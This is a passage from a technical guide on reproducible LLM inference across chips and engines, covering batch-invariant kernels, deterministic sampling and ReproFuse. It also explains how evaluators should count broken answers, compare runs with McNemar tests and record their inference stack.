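| LMSYS | SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 1.24 to 1.55 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 to 1.6 |
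| Xin and colleagues, on GSM8K | SGLang | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | about 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Xin and colleagues, on chats and long documents | SGLang | the same two | 1.59 to 6.34 |
| Xin and colleagues, on chats and long documents | vLLM | the same two | 2.83 to 10.3 |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | more than 2 |

The largest slowdowns come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so a queue built up. Evaluators who run a fixed set of questions don't have to keep up with incoming requests, so the GSM8K figures are probably a better guide for them.

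Much of this slowdown looks avoidable. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that batch size affects the result mainly because the engine uses it to choose kernels and settings. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices before the run starts. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal modes.

Another approach is to keep the batch size constant. When it is, most ordinary kernels give a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch or what the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads batches to a fixed size. *BlockLock* fixes both the size and layout of the batch, and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM.

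### Which chips and models the deterministic modes cover

Early editions of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed an NVIDIA H100 or newer as a requirement for the batch-invariant mode. By late November 2026, the document listed NVIDIA chips from the A100 onwards, three generations of AMD Instinct chips and Intel GPUs, but still described the mode as a beta. A separate edition covers two of Huawei's Ascend product lines. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also lists options for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend chips.

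This support should make each chip's outputs repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that an AMD chip's outputs will match an NVIDIA chip's, or that an H100's will match a B200's. Even in deterministic mode, SGLang's default attention library depends on the chip.

The modes can also fail on a single chip. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits on one H200 while varying the batch, how the engine split the prompt, and whether it used cached text. They also compared the logits from generating an answer token by token with those from processing the same answer in one pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with each of two attention libraries. SGLang's mode also passed them all with FlashAttention 3, but with Triton its logits matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between token-by-token generation and a single pass.

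Gemma 3 4B did much worse. Both engines failed some comparisons of every kind, and when only the batch changed, vLLM with FlashAttention 3 matched in 193 of 296 cases. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. An evaluator should look for the exact model on the list, then test it by sending the same prompts in several batches. Slightly different logits often produce the same text, so these failures matter most to someone who needs exact replay.

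### Checking fast output with LLM-42

LLM-42 lets the engine generate text in the normal way and corrects any tokens that depended on the batch. For each request that needs a repeatable answer, it works as follows:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing in other requests in an arbitrary way, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates a block of tokens, for example 32, using the ordinary fast kernels and whatever batch happens to be running.
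3. It runs the block through the model again in a single pass. This replay always has the same size, so the kernels always add in the same order.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the replay and discards the rest of the block.
5. It replaces the cached values from the fast run with those from the replay, so that small rounding differences cannot affect later tokens.

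A replay is fast because the chip processes many tokens at once. Longer blocks reduce the time per token further, but a mismatch then wastes more work. Gond and colleagues found that the engine had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46.4% with blocks of 256. They chose to replay short blocks from several requests together.

LLM-42 works best when few requests need deterministic output. With one such request among eleven, it produced 911 tokens per second, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows every request. In a benchmark run, however, every request needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's mode in most of their tests under that condition, but SGLang's mode has since improved. Based on the throughputs that Xin and colleagues measured on a newer version, LLM-42 would now handle such a run at about 54% of the speed of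 SGLang's mode on chats and 91% on long documents.

The replay is only as portable as its kernels. On another type of chip, those kernels may round differently and approve a different token.

### ReproFuse's four rules

Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to fix the order of addition on every chip. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It replaces the kernels for the model's linear layers, the multiplications by weight matrices that account for most of the arithmetic. In the new kernels, the order of addition depends only on the sizes of the matrices. Four rules ensure this:

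1. **Use only standard arithmetic.** ReproFuse avoids tensor cores and uses FP32 multiply-and-add instructions, whose rounding the IEEE standard specifies exactly. Merely asking for FP32 is not enough, because NVIDIA's tensor cores can process FP32 numbers in TF32, a format with roughly the precision of FP16. PyTorch has a setting that turns TF32 off, but it does not affect kernels written in the Triton language. When the researchers relied on that setting alone, all nine test multiplications still used TF32. Standard arithmetic took 2.4 times as long as TF32 for typical generation steps and 5.6 times as long for prompts.

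2. **Do not tune on the machine.** An automatic tuner times many configurations of a kernel and keeps the fastest. The same search chose the same configuration on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. On the A100, repeating the search changed the winner for one shape. The tuned kernels still gave identical bits on all three chips for 7 of the 9 shapes, because many of the tuned settings don't affect the order of addition. ReproFuse uses configurations chosen in advance, which were typically 1.4% slower than the best one found, and 22% slower in the worst case.

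3. **Split every sum in the same way.** The kernel divides the products in a sum into $S$ consecutive pieces, where $S$ depends only on the number of products and not on how many processing units the chip has. It adds up each piece and then combines the subtotals in a fixed order:

$$P_s = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{piece } s} W_{ij}\,x_j \qquad\qquad y_i = \big((P_1 + P_2) + P_3\big) + \dots + P_S$$

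For most generation steps, splitting the sum into parts was 1.9 to 5.6 times faster than adding everything in one sequence. Combining the subtotals in a fixed order was no slower than combining them as they arrived.

4. **Ignore the batch size.** The configuration stays the same for batches of 1 to 64 requests, so other requests cannot change the result. At 65 the kernel switches to a configuration for larger inputs, and the bits change. An evaluator therefore has to keep batches at 64 or below. Tuning for each batch size would save 2% to 9% of the multiplication time at a batch size of 32 on the A100 and H100, and up to 25% for batches of 16 or fewer.

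### What ReproFuse achieves and what it leaves open

The linear layers gave bitwise identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in every test. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for a total of 6,141 problems. According to the percentages they report, at least two chips produced different text on about 4,800 problems in ordinary BF16, on 9 with LayerCast and on 1 with ReproFuse.

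LayerCast had already removed nearly all the differences, so for most evaluators the main advantage of ReproFuse is speed. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. LayerCast's multiplications read an FP32 copy of the weights from memory, while ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the kernel, which halves the data the chip has to read.

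These figures compare ReproFuse with LayerCast. Ordinary BF16 inference can use the tensor cores, but ReproFuse does not. Without them, an expensive chip loses much of its advantage. For example, the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of the five kinds of multiplication tested in Llama-3.2-3B.

ReproFuse does not cover attention, position encoding, normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between layers) or the choice of the next token. With ReproFuse, the gap between the top two logits was bitwise identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of positions. It was identical at only 9.6% of positions when either chip was compared with the H100, because vLLM selects different attention and normalisation kernels on the H100. Agreement with the H100 therefore still depends on the differences being too small to change the chosen token, as it does with LayerCast.

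Cooper and colleagues ran each test on a single NVIDIA chip. The rules should work on any chip that implements FP32 arithmetic correctly, but another vendor's compiler could rearrange the additions. For models that run on several chips at once, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that always add in the same tree-shaped pattern, so the result does not depend on how many chips share the work.

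A more radical way to make outputs match across different makes of chip is to avoid rounding during addition. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the format. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) ran a language model using only whole numbers in its additions and got byte-identical logits on an ARM processor and an AMD server processor. The integer and ordinary versions had the same most probable token at 509 of 512 positions. The integer version therefore closely approximates the original model, and an evaluator would have to check that the two get the same scores.

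### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can be deterministic by their definition and still compute the model's outputs incorrectly. Different machines can also produce the same incorrect values, as the two Macs in Niimi's study did.

Exact replay is more useful for finding a defect in one unit. Normally, an evaluator has to decide whether a small difference between two machines is rounding or a fault. If the software guarantees identical bits on two chips of the same type, any difference means that something has broken the guarantee. *EigenAI* reports that varying results from a supposedly deterministic system revealed faulty memory, which the developers dealt with by turning on the memory's error correction. Because the check only compares machines with each other, finding a mistake they share still requires a reference run on a different engine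 or chip.

A deterministic score still depends partly on luck, because a greedy run records only one answer to each problem. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the same AIME score in all twelve configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested. But a problem that the model would solve in half of its sampled attempts counts as either solved or failed, and repeating the run does not change the result.

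### When to spend the compute on more samples

For a published score, Yuan and colleagues prefer many sampled runs with error bars, if the evaluator can afford them. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly in one sampled attempt, and the evaluator averages $k$ answers to each of $N$ questions. The standard deviation of the score due to sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{N\,k}}$$

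where the bar means the average over the questions. If that average is 0.1, the standard deviation on AIME's 30 problems is 5.8 points with one answer per problem, 1.4 with 16 and 0.7 with 64. For the same DeepSeek model, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the averaged score varied between hardware configurations. With 16 answers, the standard deviation was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32, and with 64 it was 0.4 and 0.7. These values are close to what sampling alone would produce, so with this much averaging the number format hardly matters.

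FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16, so generating 16 BF16 answers per problem takes about as long as generating 8 in FP32. By the formula, doubling the samples lowers the standard deviation from 2.0 points to 1.4. More samples are therefore usually a better use of time for someone comparing average scores. Exact replay is worth the extra time when a developer needs to reproduce one failure, an auditor needs to confirm one answer, or a test has to show that a software update changed nothing.

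An evaluator can also have both, because SGLang's deterministic mode works with random sampling. LMSYS describes how it adds a pseudo-random number $g_i$, calculated from a seed, to each token's logit and picks the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right)$$

The $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with its softmax probability. The same seed and logits always give the same token. Xin and colleagues found that the results still changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, so all requests in a run should use plain temperature sampling. The evaluator also has to supply a different seed for each repetition, because SGLang uses 42 by default in this mode and 64 repetitions with that seed would give 64 identical answers.

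## Deciding what to count, compare and report

After tracing a fault, an evaluator still has to decide which score to publish, and the right choice depends on what the score is supposed to describe. In the invented example, where a faulty kernel ruined 82 of chip B's 200 answers, the published score could be 41%, 69.5% or 78%.

### Several scores from one set of answers

Chip B gave 82 correct answers, 36 complete but wrong ones and 82 broken ones. Different rules for handling the broken answers give very different scores.

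| Rule for the broken answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 82 of 200 | 41.0% |
| Leave them out | 82 of 118 | 69.5% |
| Assume nothing about them | 82 to 164 of 200 | 41.0% to 82.0% |
| Replace them with chip A's answers | 150 of 200 | 75.0% |
| Use chip A's whole run instead | 156 of 200 | 78.0% |

Counting broken answers as wrong requires no judgement about causes, and nobody can raise a score by attributing failures on hard questions to the hardware. But the score then depends on both the model's ability and the condition of its output. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, encountered this problem without any hardware fault. They tested Qwen3-14B on questions about ageing, with its reasoning mode off, and it scored 20.3% under this rule. Their program could find a final answer in only 56.4% of the replies, and the model was right in 36%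 of those. They warn that an unreadable reply may contain a correct answer, a wrong one or none.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, scored the same predictions twice, dividing the number of correct answers first by the number of all answers and then by the number of valid ones. It treats the choice of denominator as a separate problem, which it lists as "denominator inflation".

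Excluding broken answers avoids counting them against the model. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, excludes calls that returned nothing and reports them separately instead of scoring them as wrong. It also excludes replies that its program cannot parse, but shows how the scores would change if these counted as wrong.

Exclusion becomes riskier as more answers are excluded. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Before analysing why agents failed, the paper removed the trials that had ended in an infrastructure failure, such as a crash of the test environment, which were about 27% of the total. Suppose an agent passed half of the remaining trials. If the infrastructure failures occurred at random, 50% is a fair estimate of its pass rate. If they occurred mostly on hard tasks or mostly on easy ones,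 the true rate could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%.

Those limits come from assuming that the agent would have failed every missing trial, and then that it would have passed them all. If $C$ of $N$ answers are correct and $M$ are broken, the score on a sound machine lies between

$$\frac{C}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C + M}{N}$$

provided that the intact answers stand. For chip B this gives 41% to 82%, a range so wide that it includes chip A's 78%. Evidence about individual answers can narrow it. Counting as wrong the three loops that also occurred on chip A, for instance, lowers the upper limit to 80.5%. If only two answers in 200 were broken, the range would be one point wide and the choice of rule would hardly matter.

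Chip B's 69.5% should be reported next to chip A's 74.6% on the same 118 questions, not next to chip A's 78%, which covers a different set of questions.

### The model or the service

People who disagree about how to count broken answers often want the score to measure different things. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve models through several providers, notes that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's capability on the assumption that the infrastructure delivers its output unchanged. For someone who wants to know that capability, chip B's broken answers are missing data. A company choosing which weights to download wants to know it because it will run the model on its own machines. It needs a score from a fault-free stack, which in the example is chip A's 78%.

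A customer who pays for answers from chip B also receives the broken ones, so the correct score for that customer is 41%, not 78%. A test of a service should also count rate limits and calls that return nothing, which *AusClinBench* reasonably excludes from its model scores.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to make results comparable across models and to reflect, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model. Moving every model to a trusted chip helps with comparison but can make the test less like actual use.

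A test of a service should match how the customer uses it. The fault on chip B appears only after 1,024 tokens, so a customer with short prompts and short answers might never see it, and the 41% applies only to prompts and answers about as long as those tested. If the customer's software automatically repeats a request after a garbled reply, the test should too. The score also needs a date, because the provider may later repair the kernel.

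Publishing both scores is often the best solution. The mistake to avoid is printing 41% next to the model's name without mentioning chip B.

### Reruns without second chances

When a working chip is available, rerunning broken answers is better than counting them as wrong or leaving them out, because it replaces missing data with real answers. But rerunning can also inflate a score. For example, if a model solves each question in half of its sampled attempts, and the evaluator reruns every wrong answer once and keeps the better result, the score rises from 50% to 75%.

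The evaluator therefore has to base the rule on the cause of a failure and set the rule before looking at the grades. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), which compares ways of combining several calls to a model, retries temporary technical failures and malformed output, but gives zero to answers that hit the length limit. Giving these answers zero is sensible on sound hardware, where they usually reflect the model or the limit. On chip B, the same rule would give zero to 54 answers that looped because of a faulty kernel. Retrying all malformed output risks inflating a model's score instead, because a model that often writes malformed answers gets extra attempts.

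After repairing the kernel, the evaluator should also rerun all 200 questions on chip B, rather than only the broken ones, and compare the result with chip A's 78%. Filling chip B's gaps with chip A's answers gives 75%, but that score mixes results from two chips and leaves any smaller errors in chip B's intact answers uncorrected.

Timeouts are harder to classify. *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever an agent had completed when its time ran out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. If a benchmark limits clock time, a slower chip can lower the score even when every token is correct. That loss is relevant when testing a service, but an evaluator who wants to measure the model should limit tokens or steps instead, or give slower machines more time.

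### Comparing two runs question by question

On the 118 intact questions, chip A got 88 right and chip B got 82. The difference of 5.1 percentage points could come from a second fault or from ordinary drift. To judge which, the evaluator sorts the questions by whether each chip got them right.

| | Right on B | Wrong on B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on A | 74 | 14 |
| Wrong on A | 8 | 22 |

Only 22 questions received different grades, 14 in chip A's favour and 8 in chip B's. If drift alone caused these differences, each was equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test asks how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8:

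$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{22} \binom{22}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.29$$

A split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur by chance 29% of the time, so the intact answers give little reason to suspect a second fault. They also don't show that the two chips are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for chip B's loss in accuracy runs from −2.7 to 12.8 points, so chip B could be slightly better or much worse. If ten times as many questions had split in the same proportion, 140 to 80, the p-value would be below 0.001.

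The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points in the paired comparison, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Treating the two averages as if they came from different sets of questions would raise it to 5.8 points and make the comparison less sensitive.

A statistically significant difference between two chips does not identify its cause. Over all 200 questions, chip A alone was right on 82 and chip B alone on 8, a split that would almost never occur by chance if the chips were equally accurate. But the test would give the same result if chip B had received the wrong chat template.

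Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to language models most thoroughly, in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, using vLLM on eight H100s in BF16, then changed one part of the setup at a time. They used a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses.

| Change | Grades that changed | Change in score (points) | p-value |
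|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| One H100 instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| A100s instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Model quantised to FP8 | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Attention and its cache in FP8 | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |

The last two changes flipped nearly the same share of grades, but only one of them lowered the score. To judge whether a change did harm, the evaluator therefore has to look at the direction of the flips as well as their number.

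The standard error for the move from H100s to A100s was 0.10 points, so the results exclude a loss of more than about a tenth of a point for this model on these questions. This is a stronger conclusion than "no significant difference". The same test can also expose faults, as with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B that scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the original. A spot check in transformers showed a much smaller loss, and Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM.

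How many questions such a test needs depends on how often grades change. If a share $q$ changes and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of $\delta$, using the one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power gives

$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,q}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a loss of one point takes about 1,900 questions if 3% of grades change, and about 12,400 if 20% do. With GPQA's 198 questions and 20% of grades changing, the test would reliably detect only losses of about 8 points or more.

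Questions that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, require computation but don't help detect a difference between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with some random sampling, and 5,604 questions always received the same grade. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 grade changes caused by a 4-bit version of the model. A developer who tests every software update could save nearly half the work by removing the questions with constant grades, but scores on the shortened benchmark would not be comparable with published ones.

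### Many changed texts and few changed conclusions

Verma used the same kind of comparison to test whether prefix caching, which has a large effect on text, also affects grades. Three models ran with greedy decoding on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions, first with the cache off and then with it on. The wrong-to-right column can be calculated from the other results.

| Model | Texts that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score (points) |
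|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.00 |

Only about one in 9 to 16 changed texts, depending on the model, also received a different grade. Llama's net gain was the largest, with about 29 questions gained and 20 lost out of 1,000, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. Verma concludes that caching caused no consistent loss on this benchmark. The study covers short mathematical answers from models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and a different task could give a different result.

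In October 2026, Xu and Chen tested whether a study's conclusions hold on a different chip. They had run a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, and they repeated the runs on an RTX PRO 6000 with the same software, requests and questions. The server used vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but the tokens still differed in about 58% of the calls. Accuracy did not change by more than one percentage point in any configuration. All nine conclusions they rechecked stayed the same, including the one about whether turning off the model's reasoning mode made it meaningfully worse.

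This evidence is encouraging but limited. Both chips belong to one NVIDIA generation, and Xu and Chen did not repeat ten of the study's other conclusions for this model. They also judged differences against a five-point margin, so a one-point change in accuracy would rarely overturn a conclusion. A study claiming a half-point improvement would have been a harder test.

Average scores can be close even when many individual grades differ, as another of Xu and Chen's comparisons shows. In separate studies, they ran a different 1.7-billion-parameter model on both types of chip, using 799 MMLU-Pro questions. It scored 38.4% and 39.2%, but about 62 questions received different grades. A 3-billion-parameter model that ran twice on the same type of chip received identical grades on all 799. These results are consistent with the chip causing the differences, though Xu and Chen did not test this explanation.

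Two models can have the same score but get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 tests, and in 145 of these the two had exactly the same accuracy. In half of those 145, the two models got different grades on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong. Compression usually affects a model more than a change of chip does, so these figures are not estimates of the effect of hardware.

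Even a paired comparison of grades misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, give examples from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. Asked which weather is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, one model chose "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit format and "cold temperatures" in BF16 and FP16. The correct answer was heavier rainfall, so all three runs scored zero. Anyone studying a model's typical mistakes would need to compare its answers rather than its grades.

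### When drift matters on a leaderboard

Pape and colleagues argue that drift makes many leaderboard claims doubtful. They write that drift shifts scores by more than the fractions of a percent that researchers often use to claim a new record, even after an evaluator corrects hidden defaults. Yet nearly all the model rankings in their experiment stayed the same, and the results of Verma, Kübler and colleagues, and Xu and Chen suggest that drift seldom changes a conclusion.

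These findings are compatible because the effect of drift depends on the benchmark and the size of the lead. The formula for two configurations of one model also roughly applies to one model's lead over another. Drift gives the lead a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q/N}$, where $q$ is the share of each model's grades that would change on another stack.

| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed $q$ | Standard deviation of the lead (points) |
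|---|---|---|---|
| The six benchmarks of Kübler and colleagues | 25,282 | 2.7% | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 20% | 3.2 |

A half-point lead is five standard deviations on the combined benchmarks and about one on GSM8K. On GPQA, it is a single question and means almost nothing. Long reasoning answers make the problem worse by raising $q$, as the spread in Yuan and colleagues' scores showed. Pape and colleagues are therefore right about narrow leads on small tests, especially for reasoning models, but their critics would be right to ignore drift when the lead is five points on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

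The half-point lead on GSM8K was doubtful even without drift. At 90% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 0.8 points because the benchmark has a limited number of questions. If researchers reported this standard error, they would make fewer claims that drift could undermine.

Hidden defaults and infrastructure faults are a greater danger to a leaderboard than drift. Running every model on the same stack does not remove this danger, because a default such as Ollama's repetition penalty can lower one model's score by more than ten points without affecting another's. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards test models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine where they can, and publish the difference.

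Stable rankings offer little reassurance to anyone who relies on individual answers. At the rates in Verma's test, a company that has checked a model's replies to 10,000 common customer questions could find 100 to 200 new errors after switching on the cache, even though the average score had not changed.

### What papers disclose about their machines

Readers can apply these tests only if they know how a model ran. To measure how often researchers report this, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, and checked a random sample of its decisions by hand.

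Three quarters of the 9,018 papers link to code or a project page. Of the 6,098 that link directly to GitHub, 3,860 link to a repository with a file listing the software it needs, 1,778 to one with code but no such file, and 460 to one that has been deleted, is empty or contains only documentation. Of the 2,257 papers with no link, 36% name the inference engine in the text.

By these counts, about 1,700 papers (19%) neither name an engine nor provide any code that could reveal it. Only 43% definitely provide a list of software, though some of the 663 links to other sites may lead to one. These lists are often incomplete records because they can omit version numbers and do not normally identify the chip.

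### A minimum record

How much an evaluator can report depends on who runs the model. The table is based mainly on Pape and colleagues' recommendations.

| | Own machines | One provider's service | A router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the files, number format, any quantisation | Exact model name, plus any revision or fingerprint the service returns | The same, for every request |
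| Where it ran | Type and number of chips, engine and version, optimisation settings | Provider, date and any known serving details | Router and version, routing policy, provider chosen for each request |
| Request | Chat template, decoding settings, context and answer limits | All settings sent to the service | The same, plus whether the router retried requests or switched provider |
| Extra evidence | A container or a list of exact software versions | A repeat on another date | A repeat with one fixed provider, if possible |

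If neither the provider nor the model version is fixed, Pape and colleagues advise describing the result as time-dependent.

Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts, because someone who reconstructs it later may miss the setting that changed the score. A program can then reject a run with missing fields, or one that identifies the model only by a label such as "main", which can later point to different files. Verma would also store checksums of the chat template, the raw answers and the individual grades.

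Published results should include enough counts for readers to apply their own rule to broken answers. The counts for the example take only a few lines.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 156 | 82 |
| Complete but wrong | 41 | 36 |
| Loops on both chips | 3 | 3 |
| Broken only on chip B | 0 | 79 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

A file with each question's number and grade is even more useful, because other researchers can use it for paired comparisons. The file can omit the questions and answers, so it would not help a developer train a model on the test. Verma's book does not include its run records, so readers cannot check its paired results question by question.

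Researchers should report the variation between repeated runs on one engine separately from the difference between engines. When a rival model's published score comes from an undocumented stack, Pape and colleagues recommend rerunning both models on a single stack.

### What evaluation bodies ask for

Official guidance has begun to mention the inference stack, but mostly as advice. The US standards agency, NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), presents the practices as voluntary.

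NAAIMES builds on that draft and adds detail on hosted models. It tells evaluators to document the provider and anything they know about how it serves the model, and to keep full logs with the model version, the test code version and all relevant settings. It warns that quantisation, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model in ways that an average score may not show. It recommends a small trial run and a comparison with the developer's published scores. This would catch a fault like chip B's, but probably not one that lowers the score by half a point. The developer may also have used a different prompt or stack, which would make the scores harder to compare.

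The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a requirement that NAAIMES mentions. It calls for model evaluations to be reproducible, but a developer could meet that demand and still repeat a systematic error.

A shared file format may do more to change everyday practice. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduced a standard structure and a public collection for results now scattered across leaderboards, papers and blog posts. According to *EEE_datastore*, a copy of the project's instructions, contributors should name the remote service they used, or the engine and its version if they ran the model themselves. The format can also store the output for each prompt, which would let people who did not run the test make paired comparisons.

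However, contributors can leave fields blank. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that this keeps valuable data in the collection. Allowing blanks is reasonable for older results, whose authors may no longer know which engine they used. For new results, a leaderboard could require contributors to name the engine and chip, and put scores without this information in a separate list.
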